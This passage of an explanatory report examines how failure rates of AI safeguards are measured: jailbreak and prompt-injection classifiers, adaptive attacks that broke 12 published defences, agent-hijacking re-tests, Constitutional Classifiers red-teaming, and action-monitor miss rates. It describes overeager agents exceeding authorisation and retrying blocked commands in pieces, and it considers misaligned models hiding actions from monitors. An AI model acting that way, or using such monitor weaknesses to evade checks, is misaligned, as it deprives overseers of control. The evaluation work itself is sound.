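| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 78% | 73–81% |

The three most accurate classifiers missed far more of the new harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B did not, and its accuracy fell 26 points almost entirely because the new set has no harmless prompts.

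Young suggests that the classifiers may have met the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Many presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, and Young wrote them expecting this to work. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database. A classifier with no information about who is asking could reasonably treat the request as harmless.

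Waibl and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty matters more than novelty here. They wrote or generated most of their harmful prompts themselves, and Qwen3Guard still missed only 5.1%. The two studies used different settings, though. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as a block. Had they counted it as a pass, the miss rate would have been 17.7%, still far below Young's figure.

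Fomin's study isolates novelty more cleanly. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, used 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total to train small classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal activations instead of its text. The usual test draws training and test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing and training on the rest.

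The classifier's AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on held-out datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. For probes built on three other language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One possible reason for the drop is that a classifier can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. If every prompt in one dataset is malicious and every email in another is harmless, the classifier can tell them apart by formatting alone. Fomin showed that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. However, removing the features that seemed to be shortcuts hardly changed the results, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the drop.

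Some classifiers score poorly because testers use them for something they were not designed to do. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a version of Llama Guard scored zero on jailbreaks. Its developers had trained it to recognise 14 categories of harmful content, and most of the jailbreaks contained nothing overtly harmful. This mismatch cannot explain another result in the same study, in which a detector built for prompt injection scored 0.721 on one set of jailbreaks and 0.004 on a set from another source. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocks that are correct.

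*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), the predecessor of Waibl and colleagues' benchmark, found the reverse of the Llama Guard result. LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost no direct harmful requests, detecting between 0% and 3.3% of them in every category. (The column headings for these two measures appear to be swapped in the paper's summary table.) A buyer who looked only at the jailbreak result would not have known that the product missed nearly all direct requests.

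Developers also find large drops in performance in their own tests. Kramár and colleagues report that a simple probe missed 13.7% of short attack prompts and 99.1% of long ones, in which large amounts of code surrounded the harmful request. A more complex probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.3% when trained on long ones as well, but the latter training cost 22 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, did no worse on long attacks than on short ones. Changing the kind of case therefore affects some classifiers far more than others, and a developer that knows about the change can sometimes train for it.

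### Harms the test leaves out

If a test leaves out a type of harm, that harm has a share of zero in the formula, so a safeguard could miss every instance of it without changing the published rate. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system.

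Gaikwad looked for this gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. The test used 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests in English, and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad excluded the 25 requests about copyright, because the model failed to reproduce song lyrics in Yoruba due to poor Yoruba rather than caution. The model gave no unsafe answers to the remaining 75 requests in English. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%), with rates between 6.7% and 10.7% for each language.

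These figures describe the model's own answers, not the misses of a classifier guarding it, but an English-only test of a classifier would have the same blind spot. The evidence is fairly thin. A small classifier judged all the answers, and no native speaker checked its Yoruba verdicts, so some of the 35 may be errors. Gaikwad's significance test (*p* = 0.0013) treats the 375 requests as independent, although they are the same 75 in five languages. On the other hand, machine translation loses slang and local references that real users would include, so Gaikwad regards the figures as a lower bound.

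Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip. Manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it covered but could not reveal errors in readings for others.

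In Gaikwad's view, automated attacks cannot close the gap because they search a fixed list of harms and cannot detect what it omits. Finding the omissions takes evaluators who know the places and languages in which people use the system. One objection is that developers learn of such harms after release and fix them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, but replies that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Developers are therefore less likely to fix harms that are reported in other languages or not reported at all.

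### Expected harm in ordinary use

Developers have a good reply to results from hard test sets. Most people who are deciding whether to turn on an action monitor want to know how much harm it will let through in ordinary use. That depends on how often each type of dangerous action occurs, how often the monitor misses it, and how much damage it does. If *r*ₖ is the share of all actions that are dangerous and of type *k*, and *h*ₖ is the average harm from one of them, the expected harm per action is

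*r*₁*m*₁*h*₁ + *r*₂*m*₂*h*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*m*ₙ*h*ₙ.

A hard test set can give good estimates of some miss rates, *m*, but no information about the frequencies, *r*. Suppose the imaginary monitor from earlier reviews 100,000 actions, of which 8 are blatantly dangerous and 2 are ambiguous but dangerous. It would let through 1.8 of the ten dangerous actions on average (8 × 5% + 2 × 70%). Someone who applied the 63.5% from the hard test to all ten would expect 6.35, about three and a half times the correct number.

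Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgement when choosing a classifier. They weighted mistaken blocks on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare compared with ordinary use. On this weighted measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 2.0%, even though it missed between 6% and 21% of attacks, depending on the dataset. The weighted figure is useful for deciding what to deploy, but anyone who read it as a miss rate would greatly underestimate how many attacks the classifier misses.

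The strength of the reply depends on the developer's own evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic has not published how often Claude Code attempts each type of dangerous action, so neither the 17% nor the 81.0% is an estimate of expected harm in ordinary use.

An average over all users can also hide large differences between them. Someone who writes code alone on a laptop may rarely encounter an ambiguous case, while an engineer who maintains shared servers may encounter several a day. For the engineer, a test full of ambiguous requests could be closer to ordinary use than a sample of everyone's traffic. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

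The reply also assumes that nobody is choosing the cases in order to cause harm. An attacker can keep using whichever type the safeguard misses most often, and the relevant miss rate is then the highest of the *m*ₖ rather than their average.

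## Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and attacker effort

Whether anyone is choosing cases in order to cause harm depends on the threat model. Tests of AI systems deal with at least five sources of harm:

- An overeager agent does more than its user authorised, like the one that tried to delete branches on a shared server.
- An agent makes an honest mistake when it misreads the situation.
- An injected instruction redirects the agent from its user's task.
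- A malicious user asks for something harmful and tries to get past the safeguards.
- A misaligned model pursues an aim that neither its developer nor its user gave it, and may conceal what it is doing.

A safeguard's failure rate against one kind of threat is poor evidence of how it handles others. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a user can clear a block by explicitly naming the dangerous action. This suits an overeager agent, because the problem is that the agent has gone beyond what the user wanted. A malicious user would give consent, so the 17% miss rate on overeager actions doesn't show how well auto mode would stop that user.

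Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both deliberate attacks, but the attacker and victim differ. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to obtain content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, for example to steal private data or delete files.

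The five sources also differ in how they respond to a safeguard. Honest mistakes do not become subtler when a classifier catches the obvious ones, so averaging over a representative sample is a sensible way to measure them. Attackers change their behaviour after a block, and an overeager agent falls somewhere in between. The agent in Ji and colleagues' test often retried a blocked command in smaller pieces, without trying to deceive anyone.

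Before release, testers have no sample of real attacks by a misaligned model, so they must invent the attacks themselves. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that the same action monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful cases or as many as 23.0%, depending only on the attacks used.

Anthropic's 17% and Ji and colleagues' 81.0% both come from evaluations without an attacker, so attacker effort cannot explain the gap between them. Attacker effort does matter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, where the gaps can be even larger.

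### The average attack and the best attack

A static test set is a collection of attacks that testers finalize before they try the safeguard. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the safeguard behaves. The two kinds of test measure different things.

Write *s*(*x*) = 1 if attack *x* succeeds and 0 if it fails. A static test with *n* attacks measures the average

*A* = [*s*(*x*₁) + *s*(*x*₂) + … + *s*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*.

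An attacker with a budget *B*, which could be time, money or a number of attempts, needs only one success. The outcome of that search is

*S*(*B*) = the largest *s*(*x*) among the attacks tried before the budget runs out,

which is 1 if any of them works and 0 if none does.

Suppose a classifier blocks 9,990 of the 10,000 attacks in a static set. The attack success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten that work can use it repeatedly. Testing another 90,000 attacks from the same source would make the 0.1% estimate more precise, but would not show how long a determined attacker needs to find one that works, because that attacker does not pick attacks at random from the tester's collection.

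Known attacks also become less useful as tests over time. Developers can train a safeguard on published attacks or adjust it until it blocks them, which lowers the average attack success rate even if new attacks work as well as ever. Nasr and colleagues warn that defences that stop almost every attack in a public benchmark often give way quickly when someone designs a new one.

### Twelve published defences

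Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested that warning on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

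Nasr and colleagues revised their attacks according to each defence's responses. They used several kinds of automated search and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They then checked the attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely fooled the automatic scoring. For most of the defences, the attack success rate rose above 90%:

| Approach | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
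|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% or 95% for MELON |

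Static attacks had succeeded much less often: as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching in one benchmark, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, according to its developers.

On a selected group of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's human participants collectively succeeded every time. The 100% rate means that at least one person among hundreds succeeded in each case, not that a typical participant did.

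The researchers deliberately gave themselves ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, and did not try to establish how hard it is to break. This follows a long-standing convention in security research, which assumes that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of resources. Without that assumption, a failed attack could mean either that the defence is strong or that the tester stopped too early.

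They accept that some systems, such as encryption, are secure only because breaking them would take too much computation. But they distinguish a calculation that no existing technology could complete from one that takes a cluster of ordinary graphics processors a day. In their view, a defence that the second kind of calculation can break should not count as secure in the way encryption is.

The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of its design. Either figure would be hard to interpret in a test report that didn't state what the attacker was assumed to know.

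Nasr and colleagues also warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They followed each original paper's test procedure, so the benchmarks and definitions of success vary. For example, RPO's 98% (the higher of two results) is for jailbreaks and MELON's 76% is for prompt injection, so the two figures do not show that MELON is safer.

The headline figure applies only partly to deployed systems. Many of the 12 defences were research proposals, though Model Armor, a commercial Google service, fared no better than most. The automated attacks on classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score, which a real product may not reveal. The researchers mainly tested each defence by itself, whereas a developer can also ban accounts that repeatedly trigger blocks. The researchers also got past combinations of several classifiers, but they still regard classifiers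 as a useful, limited layer that stops unsophisticated attackers.

A near-zero attack success rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a product would withstand someone who studies it. These results don't, however, support a claim that 90% of attacks on a given product will succeed. Nasr and colleagues add that no experiment can prove a defence robust, so a tester can only try hard to break it and fail.

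### The US government's hijacking re-test

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

The agent ran on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The model was among the best at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo, a public test framework developed at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. While working on a legitimate task, the agent encounters instructions planted by an attacker. It counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

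The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the office tasks. On office tasks they had set aside for testing, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model had not changed, so the 70-point rise came from the attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker would not need detailed knowledge of the victim's environment.

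(The match with Ji and colleagues' 81.0% is a coincidence, since their test had no attacker.)

Even without developing new attacks, CAISI raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% to 80% by trying each attack 25 times instead of once.

Many tests fall between fixed and adaptive, because the testers develop attacks against one system and then run them on another. The AI security company Gray Swan later hosted a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, reports that successful attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. An attack developed on a less robust model is therefore a weak test of a more robust one. This is a reason for caution about Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because the company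 had optimised its attacks against an earlier Claude model.

### What success costs

Testers can measure how much effort a successful attack takes, instead of whether an attacker can succeed. In traditional computer security, a system's work factor is the effort an attacker must spend to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of language models should report a similar measure. In its hypothetical example, a tester asks two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%.

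One study measured attacker effort as the amount of computation an attack uses, across ten openly available models and three types of attack. It compared two versions of a small Qwen model, one of which had extra safety training. The extra training cut one attack's success rate within ten queries from 98% to 75%, but another attack's rate rose from 36% to 67%. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the training affected the other.

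The computation needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm in the same model. One attack had nearly the same success rate on the smallest and largest of three other Qwen models (99% and 94%), but it needed 2.8 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the largest.

Some of that increase may arise because the measure includes the computation used to run the target model, so a larger model takes more computation to attack even if attacks succeed just as readily. The measure also leaves out human labour, which matters a great deal if people still find attacks that automated methods miss.

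*TRACE* (2026) contains a simple way of combining effort with success. If an attacker spends an average effort *b* on each harmful goal, and the attack succeeds for a share *ASR* of the goals, the expected cost of one success is

*c* = *b* / *ASR*.

Dividing the average number of queries per goal by the success rate gives the average number of queries per success. At 20 queries per goal and a 5% success rate, each success takes 400 queries on average. Halving the success rate doubles that number. The formula works only when the same test recorded both numbers, and the result is in whatever unit of effort that test used. It is undefined when no attack succeeds, because the success rate is then zero.

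### Four ways of measuring the Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published each kind of measurement for its Constitutional Classifiers: a block rate on synthetic attacks, hours of red-teaming (testing by people who play the attacker), the outcome of a public challenge, and refusals on real traffic. However, these measurements were not all made on the same system.

For example, the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), reports in its summary more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, strong results on automated tests, and only 0.38 percentage points of additional refusals on real traffic. But the red-teamers attacked an early prototype, and the refusal figure is for a later system that Anthropic had tested only automatically. The paper is open about this, but someone who read only the three results could easily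 miss it.

**Paid red-teaming.** Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and estimates that 183 actively participated. It offered them up to $15,000 for a single approach that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

None of the 113 reports that participants submitted met this standard for all ten questions. One appeared to, but Anthropic traced its apparent success to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Nine reports answered more than six questions.

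The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the result shows what a very strict classifier can withstand.

Anthropic's best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. After a first submission, participants learned which of their answers had passed, which helped them. But they earned the reward at half the full level of detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger, which favoured Anthropic.

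Anthropic tested the later system on 5,681 synthetic jailbreak attempts focused on chemical weapons, generated with methods it had kept out of the classifiers' training. The guarded model refused more than 95% of them. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points.

The same paper shows how an average success rate differs from the result of a search. Anthropic took a random tenth of the prompts from its paid red-teaming and found that 0.5% of them worked against the prototype. By the same half-detail standard, nine reports had answered more than six of the ten questions.

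**The public challenge.** In 2025 Anthropic also let the public attack a version of the system for seven days. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports that the challenge involved about 3,700 hours of effort and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four participants obtained harmful answers to all eight questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

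In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported further red-teaming of the older design and of three newer ones. They defined a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. In 695,000 queries to the older design, red-teamers found 13 such attacks, four of which drew answers to all eight questions. The red-teamers who found those four reported that each took an average of 27 hours to discover.

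Red-teamers tested the final design, which Anthropic calls production-grade, for an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions.

| System | Refusals on real traffic | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025 paper) | About 44% | About 4,720 hours of paid red-teaming | No universal jailbreak |
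| Later system for chemical weapons (2025 paper) | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 5,681 synthetic attempts | More than 95% refused |
| Public challenge version (2025) | Not stated | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| Older design (2026 paper) | 0.073% | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of them universal |
| Production-grade design (2026 paper) | 0.05% | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, none universal |

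Anthropic calls the final design its most robust so far, and it probably does improve on the older one. The final design had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while the older design's rate would have produced nearly four. The comparison with the newer designs is less certain. One of them had two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, equivalent to 1.75 in 198,000, and the difference between that and one could easily be due to chance.

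Results also depend on who does the red-teaming. For another of the newer designs, participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later reported an automated attack that succeeded against a deployed version of the classifiers (Davies and colleagues).

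### Why hours and block rates do not convert

A developer might publish either "no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours" or "95% of attacks blocked". The first is the time attackers spent without finding a universal jailbreak, and the second is the share of attacks that failed, so neither can be worked out from the other.

A classifier that lets through 1% of attack attempts would allow 1,980 successes in 198,000 attempts, yet Anthropic's red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Both figures could be correct for the same classifier. A block rate counts single attempts, most of which would at best answer one question, perhaps in little detail. A high-risk vulnerability is one approach that works for at least six out of eight questions.

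Evaluators also can't calculate a classifier's block rate from the fact that they found no universal jailbreak. The classifier might block 99.9% of attempts, or it might block 95%, with the successes scattered and no single approach working for every question.

To convert hours into a block rate, a tester would need to know how many attempts people make in an hour, how their chance of success changes as they learn, and how often an approach that works for one question works for the rest. The first is easy to calculate, at about 114 attempts an hour for the production-grade design. The other two are much harder to measure. A static test set contains no information about learning, because the people who wrote the attacks did not see how the safeguard handled one before writing the next.

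The 1,736 hours are a total for all participants, but the person who found the one high-risk vulnerability needed only 30. A reader who took the total as the time a single attacker would need could overestimate that time more than fiftyfold. A large total is also not equivalent to one long search, because many people working for a few dozen hours each may try the same obvious ideas. One person working for a year might get further than any of them.

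### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort as the working time its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, which avoids the ambiguity of a collective total. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly a fortyfold increase.

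The first system took 10 minutes to break because the tester found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the second took 7 hours because it required an entirely new jailbreak. The 10 minutes therefore partly reflect other people's earlier work, and the same system might have taken much longer to break before the weakness became known. Similarly, a system that takes 7 hours to break can take 10 minutes once someone publishes a working attack, unless the developer fixes the problem first.

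The time needed to break safeguards also depends on the request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, gave times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found that some companies' safeguards took far longer to break than others', and it attributes this mostly to how much effort each company had put into them. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Reporting a single time for a model would hide most of this variation.

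The institute expects novices to need far longer than its specialists. It also cautions that it measures whether a model complies with forbidden requests, not whether the answers are accurate or a novice could use them. The systems it tested were released by October 2025, so the times describe older products than those people use now.

### When everything breaks

The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. In Gray Swan's competition, participants hijacked all 13 models at least once, and Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences they tested. If enough effort can break every safeguard, a buyer can't use a verdict of "broken" to choose between products, and a developer could reasonably complain that the test is impossible to pass.

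The complaint is a reasonable objection to a pass-or-fail verdict, but the same tests also show large differences between products. CAISI reports that the 13 models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI also expressed such differences in money. In July 2026 it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works for more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

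| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for hacking requests alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

All four might have failed a pass-or-fail test with a large enough budget, but the estimates show that the strongest cost at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest.

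These prices need as careful a reading as block rates do. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit that depends on how far FAR.AI searched. It does not show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs more to jailbreak, because the true cost for either could be $15,000 or $1 million. The prices also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert knowledge multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak with its own tools, so a tester with different tools would get different prices.

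Researchers also disagree about what a test is for. Nasr and colleagues want to find out whether a defence works in principle, so they treat the attacker's budget as irrelevant. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender does not need perfect robustness and should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers. The first approach suits testing a researcher's claim to have solved prompt injection, because one reliable attack refutes it. The second suits a buyer, who has to choose among imperfect products and can compare the cost of an attack with what an attacker would gain.

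That comparison depends on the threat model. Someone planning a prompt injection against a company's coding agent may gain far more than $14,000 from the data the agent can reach, so a cost that deters a casual attacker may not protect the company. The attacker also has to attack the product the company chose, so a company that buys a stronger safeguard benefits directly.

FAR.AI points out that a malicious user seeking help with a weapon is likely to try several models, so the public's protection depends heavily on the weakest models capable of helping. A developer that raises the cost of breaking its model from $300 to $14,000 makes that model much harder to misuse, but the attacker may just switch to a competitor's.

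## Testing one component or the whole product

A published failure rate may describe one part of a product or all of it. In a component test, testers give inputs directly to one part, such as a classifier, and record what it decides. In an end-to-end test, they run the whole product as a user would and record whether harm results. The end-to-end failure rate can be higher or lower than the classifier's, because some harmful actions never reach the classifier and other safeguards stop some of the harmful actions it lets through.

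### Actions the monitor never sees

Suppose a share *u* of harmful actions never reaches the action monitor, and the monitor misses a share *m* of the rest. The product lets through all of the first group and some of the second:

system miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

Even a perfect monitor, with *m* at zero, would leave a system miss rate of *u*.

Ji and colleagues published the counts needed to apply this to auto mode. Of the 142 unsafe actions in their test, 51 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, so *u* is 35.9%. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91, so *m* is 70.3%. The formula then gives

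0.359 + 0.641 × 0.703 = 0.810,

which is the published 81.0%. Someone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended needs the 81.0%, while an engineer trying to improve the classifier needs the 70.3%.

Skipping review lowers the false positive rate, though, because the classifier cannot block a safe action it never receives. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed (31.9%). Another 42 safe actions skipped review, so the rate for the whole product was 19.8%.

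The value of *u* depends heavily on the work. Nearly all the unreviewed unsafe actions came from the file-deletion task:

| Task | Unsafe actions | Never reviewed | Missed when reviewed | System miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 84 | 49 (58.3%) | 29 of 35 (82.9%) | 92.9% |
| Other three tasks | 58 | 2 (3.4%) | 35 of 56 (62.5%) | 63.8% |
| All four | 142 | 51 (35.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 81.0% |

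The test's design contributed to this. The simulated storage service kept its records in a file inside the project folder, so editing that file counted as deleting the stored items. With a real storage service, the agent would normally have to send a command, which the classifier would review. Ji and colleagues point out that some real projects do keep such records in their own folders, such as those that define how a company's servers are set up. *u* could be large for people who work on those projects and may be close to zero for many others.

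Products also differ in what they send for review. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems that approve or block an agent's commands, but left out OpenAI's Codex because its automatic reviewer, by default, examines only requests that reach outside the agent's workspace. Most of the harms in the paper's tests happened inside the workspace, so *u* would have been close to 1 and the quality of the reviewer would hardly have affected the results.

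### Dividing up the 64-point gap

The formula can also show how much of the gap between 17% and 81.0% comes from unreviewed actions. Treat Anthropic's 17% as a value of *m*, the classifier's miss rate on actions it reviews. Combining each miss rate with each level of coverage gives four possible system miss rates:

| | Classifier misses 17% | Classifier misses 70.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reviews every action | 17% | 70.3% |
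| 35.9% of unsafe actions skip review | 46.8% | 81.0% |

Both coverage and the classifier's performance change between the top left of the table and the bottom right. If coverage changes first, it adds 30 points and performance then adds 34. If performance changes first, it adds 53 points and coverage then adds only 11.

The order matters because an unreviewed action adds a miss only if the classifier would have caught it. Leaving a third of unsafe actions unreviewed therefore adds many more misses when the classifier catches 83% of the actions it reviews than when it catches 30%. Coverage accounts for nearly half of the gap if it is calculated first, using the 83% rate, but only a sixth if it is calculated second, using the 30% rate. Both calculations are correct, and in both, the classifier's weaker performance on these cases accounts for more than half of the gap.

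This split rests on two assumptions. The first is that Anthropic's 17% describes only actions the classifier reviewed. Anthropic labelled the figure classifier performance but did not say whether any of the 52 actions were edits inside a project folder. The second is that the classifier would have missed 70.3% of the skipped edits if it had reviewed them, which nobody tested. "Performance" here also includes every difference between the two tests other than coverage, such as how ambiguous the requests were and how each team judged the actions.

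### When a component test overstates the risk

Other parts of a product can also prevent harm that the classifier would have allowed. If the agent attempts what the attacker wants in a share *a* of prompt injections, and the classifier misses a share *m* of those attempts, then

attack success rate = *a* × *m*.

Handing harmful actions straight to the classifier amounts to setting *a* to 1.

In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on auto mode and four other defences. They took the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used for its hijacking tests, and generated tool calls that each task did not need. These ranged from a harmless balance check to a payment to an attacker's account. They then recorded whether each defence would allow each call, regardless of whether an agent would ever make it.

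For 74 of 581 attacks (12.7%), auto mode would have allowed every call the attack required. This measures what the classifier permits, but Sharma and colleagues explain that an attack also needs an agent that reads the planted text and follows its instructions. In the Trajectory Labs test, Anthropic's latest models complied with only 0.09% of attacks with permission checks off. If both figures applied to the same attacks, roughly one attack in 9,000 would succeed. The two tests used different attacks, so this estimate only illustrates how much component and end-to-end results can differ.

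The component result still matters because if someone develops an attack that reliably fools the agent, *a* approaches 1 and the attack success rate approaches the classifier's miss rate.

Sharma and colleagues also scored each defence on all the unneeded calls, giving more weight to the more harmful ones. Auto mode allowed 30% by this measure, compared with 8% to 13% for the other four in their standard configurations. Without the weighting it allowed 54%, so many of the calls it let through would have done little damage. A defence that aims to permit only what a task needs will do better on this measure than one that aims to block dangerous actions. Auto mode also refused at most 2.5% of a set of legitimate calls, while the others refused between 5% and 40%.

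Some protection comes from outside the product. Many companies restrict which websites their software can contact, which files it can change and whether it has administrator rights. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, note that researchers have almost always tested coding agents without such restrictions. They ran 12 models on 89 coding tasks with restrictions enforced by the operating system. Under the strictest settings, every model's completion rate fell by 7 to 18 percentage points. The study did not measure how much harm the restrictions prevent, but they apply whatever the agent's action monitor decides. A test without these restrictions therefore omits a safeguard that some users have.

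What the agent does after a block also affects the outcome. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent safely completed the same number of branch and cluster-job tasks with auto mode as without it. In the file-deletion task the number fell from seven to six out of 32, and in the service-restart task it rose from 14 to 19. Ji and colleagues credit the rise to the classifier blocking unauthorised restarts, but only one of the 14 actions it blocked in that task was unsafe. The blocks may have made the agent more cautious, or the difference may be chance, because each request ran only once in each mode.

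### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Developers often describe their safeguards as layers. Whether the layers' miss rates can be multiplied to get an overall miss rate depends first on how the layers combine.

Auto mode's classifier has two stages and blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so adding the second stage can raise the miss rate but not lower it. The first stage missed 6.6% of overeager actions and the full classifier missed 17%. The second stage therefore cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had flagged, but it also cleared about 95% of the harmless ones.

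In other products, any single layer can block. A harmful case then has to get past all of them, so with two layers

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × (the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses).

The combined miss rate equals *m*₁ × *m*₂ only if the layers are independent, meaning the second layer does as well on the harmful cases the first one misses as it does on other harmful cases. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss 1%. If both layers miss exactly the same cases, the combined rate stays at 10%.

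Layers tend to fail together when some cases are harder than others for all of them. Take two imaginary layers that each miss 1% of easy cases and 91% of hard ones:

| Type of case (illustrative) | Share of cases | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.8% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

Within each type the layers are independent. Overall, they miss 8.3% of cases together, eight times what multiplying 10% by 10% would suggest.

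Few published studies allow a check on whether safeguards' mistakes are independent, but Anthropic's study of 1,053 professional testers does. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode allowed 11.0%. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 commands would have passed both, but 110 did. Testers approved 95% of the commands that auto mode missed and 85% of those it caught, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Multiplying the two miss rates would have only slightly underestimated how many commands passed both, partly because the testers approved so many commands that the overlap could not have been much larger.

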